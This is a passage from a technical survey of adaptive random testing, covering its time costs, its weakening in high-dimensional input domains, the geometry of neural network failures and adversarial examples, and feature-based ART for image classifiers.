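The distance-based method spent more than three times as long choosing a test as running it. It also tended to choose long sequences, which took longer to run, because they can differ in more places. The q-gram method completed nearly as many tests as random testing and covered slightly more of the applications, but random testing had the highest coverage on the two simplest.

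The abstract reports that the q-gram method covered four times as many unique targets as random testing. On average, the q-gram method covered 1.7 page transitions per run that no other method reached, compared with 0.4 for random testing. The experiment measured coverage rather than failures and had only five runs per application, so it is better evidence that the method is fast enough to use than that it finds more faults.

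### When a test takes seconds or minutes

When tests are slow, the time spent calculating distances hardly matters. If each test is a one-minute simulation with a handful of numbers as input, then with ten candidates, 10-nanosecond distance calculations and r = 0.6, plain FSCS saves time at any failure rate above about one in 1.3 billion. Nobody could run enough one-minute simulations to find a failure that rare, so testers don't need a faster version.

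The same is true when a person has to grade a language model's answers. Grading 1,000 answers at one minute each takes almost 17 hours. FSCS needs about 5 million distances to choose the 1,000 prompts. At a microsecond each, the distances take 5 seconds, so ART saves time overall if it avoids a single test. At a millisecond each, they take 83 minutes, and ART makes up that time if it avoids about 83 answers that random testing would have needed.

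Drawing candidates may cost more than comparing them. The break-even formula treats them as free, which is reasonable for random numbers but not for prompts that someone has to write or a model has to generate. If one candidate takes time g to produce and distances cost nothing, random testing spends g + t per test and FSCS spends kg + t. FSCS then pays only if

t > g(rk − 1)/(1 − r).

With ten candidates and r = 0.6, adaptive random testing saves time only if running and grading a test takes more than 12.5 times as long as producing one candidate. If r is 0.9, it must take more than 80 times as long. For a model that writes a prompt in 2 seconds, a test would have to take more than 25 seconds in the first case and more than 160 seconds in the second. Keeping five old candidates each time, as Huang, Chen and colleagues do, lowers the first figure from 12.5 to 5. Choosing from a collection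 of existing prompts eliminates the time spent producing candidates.

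## What happens when inputs have many dimensions

Each input to a program adds a dimension to its input domain. Most of the examples so far have had two dimensions, but even a small picture has hundreds or thousands. The number of dimensions doesn't affect random testing, but ART depends on distances, which behave very differently in many dimensions.

Suppose each input variable ranges from 0 to 1 and the failures fill a single cube, the shape that suits ART best. If the failure rate is θ, the cube's sides have length θ^(1/d) in d dimensions. The table uses θ = 0.001, and its last row is for a 28 by 28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels.

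| Dimensions | Side of the cube | Share of the domain within 5% of an edge | Cells after halving every axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 19% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 41% | 32 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 65% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 99.997% | about 10^30 |
| 784 | 0.99 | almost 100% | about 10^236 |

In two dimensions, the failing inputs occupy a small patch, and a passed test is evidence about nearby inputs. In ten dimensions, a cube-shaped failure region spans half of every axis even though only one input in a thousand fails. Two failing inputs at opposite corners of that cube are 1.58 apart, while two random inputs are about 1.27 apart on average. Two inputs can therefore be in the same compact failure region without being close to each other.

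The last column shows why a tester can't fill the gaps either. Halving each axis is the coarsest way to divide a domain evenly, but for the digit picture it still produces so many cells that any feasible test set would leave nearly all of them empty.

### Why the tests drift to the edges

The third column shows how often random tests land near an edge. FSCS tests land there more often, which is known as the boundary effect. The average squared distance from a candidate to a random point in the domain is d/12 plus the candidate's squared distance from the centre. Candidates far from the centre therefore tend to be far from the earlier tests, so the max-min rule is more likely to select them.

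In 2008, Chen and colleagues called this edge preference a by-product of pushing tests apart. The preference grew with the number of dimensions and weakened as tests accumulated. In higher dimensions, it was stronger with exclusion zones than with FSCS.

Chen, Kuo and Liu (2009) measured the effect in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing* by cutting one axis into 128 equal slices and counting the tests in each. An even spread would put 1/128 of the tests in every slice. After 10,000 FSCS tests, the gap between the fullest and emptiest slices was 1% of that share in one dimension, 23% in two, 87% in three and 101% in four.

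Tests near an edge rarely hit a cubic failure region that has to fit inside the domain. In ten dimensions with θ = 0.001, a test with even one coordinate within 5% of an edge hits the cube in at most about a tenth of the cube's possible positions. Kuo, Sim and colleagues (2007), in *Enhanced random testing for programs with high dimensional input domains*, made a similar argument by dividing the domain into a central half and an outer half of equal volume. At a failure rate of 0.05%, the cube is wider than the outer band from four dimensions up, so even a cube touching the border extends into the central half, while FSCS puts most of its tests in the outer half.

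### What the simulations found

The LSH-ART paper by Huang and colleagues includes simulations of the original methods in up to ten dimensions. The table gives the number of tests each method needed, divided by 1/θ, for a failure rate of 0.1%. Each figure is an average over 3,000 runs.

| Dimensions | FSCS, one cube | Exclusion zones, one cube | FSCS, one strip | FSCS, 25 small cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
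| 1 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 1.22 | 0.97 | 2.89 |

Random testing scored between 0.96 and 1.04 in these simulations, so differences of a few percent mean little. When the failure region was a single cube, FSCS needed 44% fewer tests than random testing in one dimension, but only 8% fewer in four. It needed more tests than random testing in five dimensions, and almost three times as many in ten. FSCS lost its advantage in fewer dimensions when failures were more common. At a failure rate of 1%, it was already slightly worse than random testing in four dimensions, and it needed 3.9 times as many tests in ten. At 0.01%, it needed about as many tests as random testing in five dimensions and 2.2 times as many in ten.

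In ten dimensions, a faster version of FSCS that uses forgetting, limited to 60 remembered tests, needed 9.2 times as many tests as random testing. This fits the finding that the edge preference is strongest when there are few tests to compare with. LSH-ART, another faster version, needed 2.6 times as many, slightly fewer than exact FSCS. Mao, Zhan and colleagues also found in *KDFC-ART* that an approximate search beat the exact one in high-dimensional domains. If measuring distances less accurately improves the results, the distance rule itself is probably making them worse.

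Evidence on inputs with so many dimensions is scarce. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 96% of the simulation studies used two dimensions. At most four papers used any given number of dimensions above four, and no paper used more than 15.

### A cube that always contains the centre

These simulations have a flaw that gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. A cube inside the domain with sides longer than 0.5 always covers the centre, because on each axis it spans more than half the range and so includes the midpoint. In ten dimensions, this applies to any failure rate above 1/1,024, or just under 0.1%. For the cube in the bottom row of the table, FSCS needed about 2,900 tests and random testing needs 1,000, but a tester who starts at the centre needs only one.

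At the same failure rate, this is true in every higher dimension. In fewer dimensions, the centre is still a better choice than a random input. It lies inside the cube for 27% of the cube's possible positions in nine dimensions and 0.4% in five, compared with 0.1% for a random input.

So the poor results for FSCS are partly due to where the simulations put the failures. There is no particular reason to expect a real program to fail when every input is in the middle of its range. FSCS saved about half the tests on el2 and cel, which take four inputs each, while the simulated saving for a four-dimensional cube with a similar failure rate is only 8% to 16%. This fits the earlier suggestion that both programs fail near the edges of their domains.

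In ten dimensions, each of the 25 small cubes meant to represent a point pattern spans 36% of every axis, so the cubes hardly resemble isolated points.

A program with many inputs may well fail because of only a few of them. Suppose two inputs out of ten matter and the failures form a small square in those two. The failure region then extends across the full range of the other eight. With θ = 0.001, the square has sides of 0.03, and the centre of the domain is barely more likely to fail than any other point. But the eight irrelevant inputs contribute four fifths of the average squared distance between tests, so ART should perform much like random testing, as it does in the strip column.

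Experiments on real programs don't show the steady decline seen in the cube simulations either. Huang and colleagues ran the LSH version of FSCS on 23 programs with planted faults and up to 12 inputs. It needed fewer tests than random testing on 13 of them. They name three programs on which it needed more. Those three have six or eight inputs, while four other programs have 10 to 12, so the number of inputs alone evidently doesn't determine the result.

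### Attempts to correct the edge preference

One remedy is to draw more candidates from the middle. In the 2009 method by Chen and colleagues, each coordinate of a candidate is a weighted average of two uniform random numbers,

αX₁ + (1 − α)X₂.

With α = 0, every value is equally likely, and with α = 0.5, the probabilities form a triangle that peaks at the midpoint. After each test, the method resets α for each axis to offset the bias in the tests so far. If 60% of the tests have fallen in the outer half of an axis, it sets α to 1/6, which gives a candidate a 60% chance of falling in the inner half.

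This improved on plain FSCS by an average of 1.65% in one dimension, 6.66% in two, 10.35% in three and 15% in four. The gain in four dimensions reached 40% at a failure rate of 25%, but at that rate random testing needs only four tests, and the cube is so large that it must contain the centre. In four dimensions, the correction also became less effective as tests accumulated, narrowing the gap between the fullest and emptiest slices by 70% after 10 tests but by only 8% after 10,000.

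The 2008 method by Chen and colleagues divides the domain into nested rings of equal volume, with one more ring than there are tests so far, and draws candidates only from rings that contain no tests. It did better than FSCS when the failure rate or the number of dimensions was high, and about the same otherwise. They tried it in at most four dimensions.

Kuo and colleagues tested two methods in up to nine dimensions. The first runs FSCS as usual but shifts each test's coordinates by half their range before running it, which swaps the edges and the centre. In a 10-by-10 domain, (9, 1) becomes (4, 6). This method beat random testing at every failure rate and in every number of dimensions they tried, and in three dimensions it settled at about 70% of random testing's F-measure. But the shift can bring distant tests together. For example, (0.1, 0.1) and (9.9, 9.9), near opposite corners, become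 (5.1, 5.1) and (4.9, 4.9), which are only 0.28 apart.

Their second method divides tests between the central and outer halves of the domain and draws them at random within each half, without measuring distances. After j passed tests, it estimates the failure rate as 1/(j + 1), calculates how likely a cube filling that fraction of the domain is to overlap each half, and sets the split accordingly. In high dimensions, this clearly outperformed random testing.

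This method does nothing to keep tests apart, so its success must come from the position of the simulated cubes. In nine dimensions, every cube with a failure rate above 0.2% contains the centre of the input domain. This bias towards the centre comes from placing large cubes inside slightly larger ones, although Kuo and colleagues presented it as a property of failure regions in high-dimensional domains. Their simulations are therefore weak evidence that either method would help on a real program.

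Joining the boundaries stops any part of the domain, edge or centre, from attracting more tests than another. The tester measures distance as if each axis were a loop, which has no edge. In the 10-by-10 domain, the values 1 and 9 are then 2 apart instead of 8. In the earlier worked example, (9, 1) was 6.08 from its nearest passed test. With joined boundaries, its nearest passed test is (2, 3), which is 3.61 away. The tester still chooses (9, 1), but by a smaller margin. Joining the boundaries should prevent the losses that come from crowding the edges, but it can't make a pass more informative when the failure region depends on only a few inputs.

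In *Investigating the dimensionality problem of Adaptive Random Testing*, Schneckenburger and Schweiggert (2008) said their approach, based on hill climbing, did not fully solve the problem but seemed very close to the theoretical optimum. But the optimum depends on what the tester assumes about the failures, and for the ten-dimensional cube it is a single test at the centre. Schneckenburger and Schweiggert also argued that prior knowledge about the failures can help, but testers generally have none.

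*Enhancing adaptive random testing for programs with high dimensional input domains* addresses programs with many inputs and programs in which some inputs are unrelated to the failure. It recommends FSCS-ART-FE, a modified version of FSCS.

### When all distances are nearly equal

Another problem is that distances between random points vary less, relative to their average, as dimensions are added. This would happen even if the domain had no edges, because the squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and such a sum varies relatively less as it gains terms. In the d-dimensional unit cube, the typical distance is about √(d/6), but its standard deviation stays near 0.24. That is almost half the average distance in two dimensions and about 2% of it in 784.

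Suppose a tester has run 1,000 random tests and draws a new random input. In two dimensions, the nearest test will typically be about 0.016 away and the farthest about 1, some 60 times as far. In 784 dimensions, the nearest will be about 10.7 away and the farthest about 12.2. When FSCS compares ten candidates in 784 dimensions, the one it picks is typically less than 2% farther from its nearest test than the average candidate is, so FSCS can spread tests only slightly farther apart than random selection already does.

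*When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proved that under broad conditions the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1 as the number of dimensions increases. *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) showed that some distance formulas, such as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, preserve more contrast than Euclidean distance. But for random points in 784 dimensions, using that sum instead of Euclidean distance raises the standard deviation of the distances only from about 2.1% of their average to 2.5%.

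The important exception is data that vary along only a few directions. An extreme case is a set of grey 784-pixel pictures, each with the same brightness in every pixel. The distance between two such pictures is 28 times their difference in brightness, since √784 = 28. Among 1,000 of them with random brightness, the nearest to a new one will be about 0.014 away and the farthest at least 14. These distances behave as they would in one dimension, even though each picture is a list of 784 numbers.

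The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is the number of independent quantities needed to describe how its data vary. It is 1 for the plain grey pictures and 2 for pictures of one printed digit shifted horizontally and vertically. Real data often have a much lower intrinsic dimension than the length of the list suggests, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and most combinations of pixel values never occur. Distances may therefore be informative again if a tester draws inputs from such data instead of uniformly from all possible lists.

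ART saves tests only if the failures also cluster along those few directions. If a network misreads the printed digit whenever the digit is more than five pixels to the right of centre, the failures form one connected region in the two-dimensional set of shifts, and ART can search that set like any other small domain. If the network instead fails when a few scattered pixels change slightly, the shifted pictures don't include those failures, so no way of spreading tests among them will find one.

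## Where a trained neural network fails

A network may fail on printed digits that are shifted too far, or on digits with a few slightly altered pixels. These two sets of failures are in different parts of the input space and can have very different shapes. Before asking whether a network's failures cluster, the tester has to decide whether to consider all possible pixel arrays, only arrays within a small distance of a real picture, or only pictures that occur naturally.

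### All possible pixel arrays

Any two numbers in range are a sensible input to the mistyped program from the opening section, so its failure rate is the fraction of the whole input domain on which it fails. There are about 10^7398 possible 32 by 32 colour images with 256 levels per value. Almost all of them are static with no correct label, so an image classifier's failure rate over the whole domain is undefined until someone adds a rule for such inputs.

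Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried one such rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They fed 10,000 arrays of random noise to classifiers of handwritten digits and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. One network failed on 98.35% of the noise. With a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, the rate fell to 68%, and a network of another type, which responds only near certain reference points, never failed. They also trained a network of the original type to reject all the noise with no loss of accuracy on real digits, so the error rate on noise is a poor measure of how well a network reads digits.

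*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the images a network confidently assigns to a class span orders of magnitude more dimensions than the natural images people assign to it. In the programs described earlier, failing inputs usually formed small regions surrounded by passing ones. Among all pixel arrays it is closer to the reverse, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe correct answers as lying on a thin sheet around the data. If assigning static to a class counts as a failure, random testing finds one almost immediately, so ART offers no savings.

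### Small changes to a real picture

A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a change too small to see, so a tester can reuse the original label as the oracle for the changed picture. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that changes the label the network assigns.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions. The first requires the network's output on the changed picture to differ from its output on the original, the second from the correct label of the original, and the third from the correct label of the changed picture. Only the third matches the definition of a failure-causing input. In practice the definitions nearly always agree if the network was right about the original and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

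They can disagree when the change is large. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added so much noise to some digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still gave the original label 51% of the time. The other 49% are failures only if the original label is still correct for a digit that people can hardly read.

Their main experiment used much smaller changes. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they succeeded every time. On MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) made one small network misread every training picture. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of only 5%.

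### From pockets to broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely finds. They suggested that the pockets might be spread like the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certain to be irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Failures spread this way would form an extreme case of the point pattern.

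Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that this analogy doesn't explain how training would produce the pockets. A classifier that treats rational and irrational numbers differently is easy to define, but there is no obvious reason for a network to learn anything like it. The only explanation Szegedy and colleagues had suggested was that deep networks are highly non-linear.

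Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause is the opposite, that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and each input changes by 0.01, up or down. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the sum rises by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.07. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.055. Changes that match the signs of the weights therefore have about 55 times the effect of random changes of the same size.

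For a network, they estimated the right direction from the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the error. A step of 0.25 per pixel in this direction made a network misread 89.4% of MNIST test digits. When they varied the step length for one digit, the wrong answers covered long, continuous ranges of step lengths, with no sign of small pockets.

Random noise was also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Networks trained on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples. *Adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, reduced this error rate to 17.9%.

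Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, then measured how many directions lead to failures. They looked for changes at right angles to one another, each moving the picture a Euclidean distance of at most 5. On one MNIST network they found an average of 44 such directions per digit, of which 25 also fooled a second network. Random changes of length 5 within the space these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time. With two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, they found only 15 directions on the first, of which two also fooled the second.

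A flat boundary can produce many such directions. If the boundary is at distance r and changes may have length L, the theorem that Tramèr and colleagues used gives (L/r)² mutually perpendicular directions that reach it, up to the number of input dimensions. When L is 5, a boundary 1 away has 25 such directions, each at the same angle to the shortest route, and a flat boundary 0.75 away would account for all 44. The count is therefore what the near-linear account would predict, and it doesn't require a boundary with a more complicated shape.

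In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes. For each picture they found the shortest change that flipped the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, which a single flat boundary can't explain. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes became noticeable only beyond the 50th direction.

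If there were a single flat boundary, the first direction would point straight at it, and every later one would run parallel to it and never reach it. The boundary must therefore curve around the picture, or boundaries with several other classes must lie close by. Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the idea of isolated pockets. They also measured random directions between the 50 axes, but could report a distance only where the boundary lay within the valid range of pixel values. For the ordinarily trained network, that was sometimes as few as 40% of the directions.

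### Connected labels and connected failures

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, examined whether all the inputs with one predicted label form a single region. They used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For pairs of images that the network gave the same label, they looked for a path from one image to the other along which the label stayed the same. They first tried a straight line. If the label changed along it, they moved the midpoint back into the region with the original label and repeated the process on each half.

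One study tested 1,000 pairs of real photographs, 1,000 pairs in which one image was an adversarial example, and 1,000 in which one was altered random noise. For every pair, it found a path between the two images along which the label stayed the same. Straight lines between real photographs kept the same label about 80% of the time. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar figure, 89%, for correctly classified pictures of ships, all of which were connected by some path.

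Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in these regions. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without changing the label. If the loop ran around a hole, no such surface would exist. They found one for all 6,000 loops they tried in six ImageNet classifiers, checking the label at closely spaced points.

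Some of this connectedness may come from a network's design rather than its training. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) cites a theorem that every label region is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it and the weights and activation function meet certain conditions. But training does seem to affect how simple the regions are. On a set of smaller pictures, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. They had adjusted the random networks to keep them from giving nearly every picture the same label.

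The failures within a connected label region may be disconnected from each other. The "puma" region contains real pumas, which pass, and other pictures that the network misclassifies as pumas. A path between two misclassified pictures may run through correctly classified ones. When Fawzi and colleagues connected a real photograph to an adversarial example, the path could start among passes and end among failures without the label ever changing. These experiments are good evidence that networks don't divide their inputs into countless fragments, but they don't show that the failures are connected.

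### Why random noise misses a huge region

Even if the failures form a single large region close to a picture, random tests may never find it. Suppose every input beyond a flat boundary fails, and the boundary is at distance 1 from a correctly classified picture. The failures then fill a *half-space*, which is connected and extends without limit.

A tester adds Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. In n dimensions, the noise has a typical length of σ√n. If that length is 10 and n is 3,072, σ is 10/√3,072, or about 0.18.

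The noise reaches the boundary only if its component in that one direction is at least 1. This component also has standard deviation 0.18, so it has to be 5.54 standard deviations above its average. The probability is

Φ(−5.54) ≈ 0.000000015,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Only about 1.5 tests in 100 million fail, even though the noise is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary. The table shows how the number of dimensions affects this result when both distances stay the same.

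| Dimensions | σ | Probability of a failure | Average tests to the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.07 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 38% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 16% | 6.3 |
| 784 | 0.36 | 0.26% | 391 |
| 3,072 | 0.18 | 0.0000015% | 67 million |

ART can't do much about this. Suppose the tester knows that the boundary is flat and at a distance of 1, but doesn't know its direction. Each passed test of length 10 rules out about 1.5 in 100 million of the possible directions. By the argument behind the limit of one half, the tester would need more than 33 million tests on average, even if they were perfectly spread. A tester who can compute the gradient could find the boundary in a single step.

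Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved a general version of this result in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). If the boundary isn't too curved, random noise in d dimensions has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to flip the label. The factor is 55 for 3,072 dimensions and about 400 for the ImageNet pictures they used.

They also considered a search for the shortest change within a random subspace of m dimensions, which reduces the factor to √(d/m). Searching 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10, so even a small directed search finds a much shorter change than extensive random sampling does. They checked the formula on 1,000 pictures for each of four combinations of network and dataset. With m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction.

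Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in the other direction. If a fraction μ of noisy versions of a picture fail, a flat boundary must be at distance

−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%, the distance from the original picture to the nearest failure is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so a typical noisy picture is more than 20 times farther from the original than the nearest failure is.

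Most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures tested came close to this prediction. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy versions were classified as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and a search found one at 0.189. In a two-dimensional slice of the input space through this picture, the failures from noise and from the search were in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. The fit isn't perfect, since another search found an error with a different label only 0.024 away.

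These distances also limit what the loop experiments can show. Swaminathan and Akgün accepted a small patch of surface when its corners had the right label and were within half a grey level per pixel of one another. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, that is a distance of about 0.76, four times the distance between the panda and the poodle error. The experiments could therefore have missed a hole of that size.

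A theorem about Gaussian noise is enough to explain close failures. If 1% of the noisy versions of a picture fail at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy versions must be within 0.23 of a failure, whatever the shape of the failure region. Noisy versions are farthest from failures when the region is a half-space. The theorem doesn't guarantee a failure near the original picture, because it applies only to the noisy versions.

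Researchers can also score a network by its *probabilistic robustness*, the probability that a random change within a given distance leaves the output the same. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for it. This score is useful when changes happen by chance. The network in the half-space example would score almost 100%, although an attacker could easily make it fail, so the score is seriously misleading when somebody chooses the changes.

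*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) supports the probabilistic approach by citing evidence that regions of small volume cause most adversarial examples. But failures can take up a tiny share of a picture's surroundings even when the failure region is large, as the half-space example shows.

### What is still unsettled

Recent work has largely moved from the shape of the failures to their cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to several resolutions and found that adversarial examples were easier to make at higher resolutions. Several theorems predict this, but they assume that each class of picture is spread fairly smoothly over the input domain. The researchers found the opposite, with each class occupying a smaller share of the domain as the resolution rose. They therefore leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design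 of the networks.

Another explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions for, so the features interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it is at least one cause of adversarial examples. An attacker could then change a feature that matters by slightly changing many unrelated features that overlap with it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds that adversarial training makes a network abandon some of its features, and that the abandoned features interfere more than the ones it keeps. The paper still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open area of research.

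This explanation is compatible with broad failure regions, because many small overlaps could add up as pixel changes do in a linear classifier. The 2013 idea that failures lie in isolated pockets now has little support, but the failures around a picture could still form one region or several.

### Failures among natural inputs

Most testers care more about the pictures a network will process in use. They can learn little about these from adversarial examples, because a camera is very unlikely to produce the required pattern of changes by chance. They need to know whether a misprediction on one natural picture makes mispredictions on similar pictures more likely.

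Ford and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They measured an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on pictures with various artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The classifier failed on 31% of pictures with altered brightness, 40% with fog, 55% with altered contrast and 74% with a blur like frosted glass. The failures depend on a condition that many pictures share.

Even so, knowing whether one picture fails is little help in predicting whether another from the same group will. Suppose a tester draws equally from these four groups and nothing else about a picture affects whether it fails. The overall failure rate is 50%. Another picture from the same group fails with probability 55% after a failure and 45% after a pass. By contrast, in the solid failure regions that Ammann and Knight plotted, nearly every close neighbour of a failure also failed.

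The effect can be much stronger when failures are rare. For example, a network might fail on half of all night scenes, which make up 1% of its pictures, and on 1% of everything else. Its overall failure rate would be 1.49%. After one failure, another picture of the same kind (night or other) would fail with probability 17%, almost 12 times the overall rate. After one pass, the probability would fall only to 1.25%.

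ART relies on passes to decide where not to test, but here a pass is weak evidence that similar pictures will pass. A failure is a strong reason to test more pictures like it, so this kind of clustering helps a tester who already has a failure much more than one still looking for the first. Spreading tests across different kinds of scene would still ensure that some were night scenes.

Algorithms that group mispredictions usually compare images in a feature space, because pixel differences can be misleading. Two night scenes may have very different pixels despite showing similar things. Two almost identical images can also give very different results. Ford and colleagues tested one classifier on pictures with heavy noise and got an accuracy of 57%. On compressed versions of the same pictures, which look nearly the same to a person, the accuracy was 10%.

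### Causes of mispredictions compared with faults in code

In a conventional program, failures cluster because a mistake on one path affects only the inputs that follow that path. Many networks also divide their input domain into pieces and apply one linear formula in each. But these formulas all come from the same weights, so nobody can trace a wrong answer to one piece or correct it there. Whether mispredictions form regions depends on why the network learned the wrong answer.

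| Cause | Closest fault in code | Where failures would lie together |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the training data | Wrong formula on one path | Among pictures with similar content |
| Spurious cue | Wrong variable in a condition | Among pictures in which the cue is misleading |
| Misplaced boundary between classes | Wrong bound in a condition | In a thin layer along the boundary |
| Random label errors | None | Mostly nowhere |

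A *gap in the training data* is the most promising case for a tester. If the training pictures included no buses at night, the network has to rely on what it learned from other pictures, and it may misclassify many such buses. The failures would form something like a block in a space that represents lighting and type of vehicle, though they would rarely fill it completely, because the network would still classify some of these pictures correctly.

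A *spurious cue* is something that usually accompanies the right answer without being part of it. Suppose nearly all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and the network learns to rely on the grass. It may then fail on cows on a beach and on horses on grass. Each group of failures could be large, extending across every breed, pose and camera angle, much as a strip extends across the inputs that don't affect a faulty condition. ART would find such failures sooner only if its distance measure gave enough weight to the background.

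Some cues, such as a watermark, are small enough to appear in any picture. If a watermark alone causes the failure, adding it to any picture that passes makes that picture fail, so the tester has the same problem as with the program that mishandles apostrophes.

A network with a *misplaced boundary* switches from one label to another in the wrong place, and it fails on the inputs between that place and the correct one. This resembles the program that tests for y ≤ 0 instead of y ≤ 1. The layer of failures may extend very far but be thin, so spreading tests over the whole domain is a poor way to find it. A tester would do better to choose pictures for which the network's confidence is low, since these are likely to be near the boundary.

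*Label errors* are different because some of the failures they cause aren't real. If 1% of a test set's labels are wrong at random, a network that classifies 99% of the pictures correctly will disagree with about 2% of the labels, and in half of those cases the network is right. These false failures would be scattered in a point pattern. Random errors in the training labels could also cause real failures, but probably only close to individual training pictures. But if the labellers consistently confused two breeds of dog, the network would probably learn the same confusion, and the failures would form a region.

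Repairing a network is also less predictable than repairing a conventional program. Correcting a wrong formula usually removes its failure region without affecting other paths, but retraining can change the answer on any input. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more robust to small changes and to most kinds of noise and blur, but on pictures with the most severe change in contrast it was only 55% accurate, compared with 86% for a network trained normally. A developer who retrains a network to remove one failure region therefore has to retest regions where the old network passed.

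## Adaptive random testing of image classifiers

To use ART on an image classifier, a tester needs a distance that is small between pictures the network will probably treat alike. Pixel differences don't provide one. If a picture consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel switches every pixel between black and white. This is the largest possible change in pixel values, yet the picture still shows the same stripes.

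*ARTDL* (Yan, Wang and Fei, 2020), the first version of ART for deep learning systems, compares images by their content instead. On average, it needed 62.74% fewer tests than random testing to find a first failure. Spreading tests out without knowing where the failures are can reduce the number needed by at most about half, so part of the gain probably has another source.

### From pictures to distances

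ARTDL measures an image's content with VGG-16, a 16-layer network for classifying photographs. Each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to shapes and parts of objects, so a tester can use the list from a late layer as the image's features. In VGG-16, the last layer before the final answer produces 4,096 numbers.

The *feature-based Euclidean distance* between two pictures is the Euclidean distance between their lists of VGG-16 features. The network under test may not be VGG-16, so the distance may miss a difference that matters only to the tested network.

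*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) offers some support for using features. In a simulated Martian environment, a search guided by feature distance produced images with a median diversity of 14.75, compared with 11.92 for the same search guided by pixel distance and 11.36 for random sampling. However, diversity was measured as a feature distance, which favours the search guided by feature distance.

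ARTDL generates candidate tests by transforming pictures. A picture of a bus still shows a bus after a slight rotation, so the new picture keeps the original label and nobody has to label it by hand. A rule like this, which predicts how a known change in the input should affect the output, is called a *metamorphic relation*. From these candidates, ARTDL runs the one whose features are farthest from those of the tests that have passed, as FSCS does with numbers.

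Yan, Wang and Fei applied the method to image classifiers and to driving models. If a driving model outputs a steering angle instead of a label, the tester has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. A stricter threshold raises the failure rate of the same model.

They justified the distance by examining the models' failure patterns, and concluded that it distinguishes failing inputs from passing ones. ART assumes something slightly different, that failures lie near one another in an unknown location. If failures also tend to lie far from passes in general, the tester knows something about where to look.

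### Why the saving can exceed one half

The limit of one half assumes that failures are equally likely everywhere, so it doesn't apply if the distance rule favours unusual pictures and networks fail more often on those.

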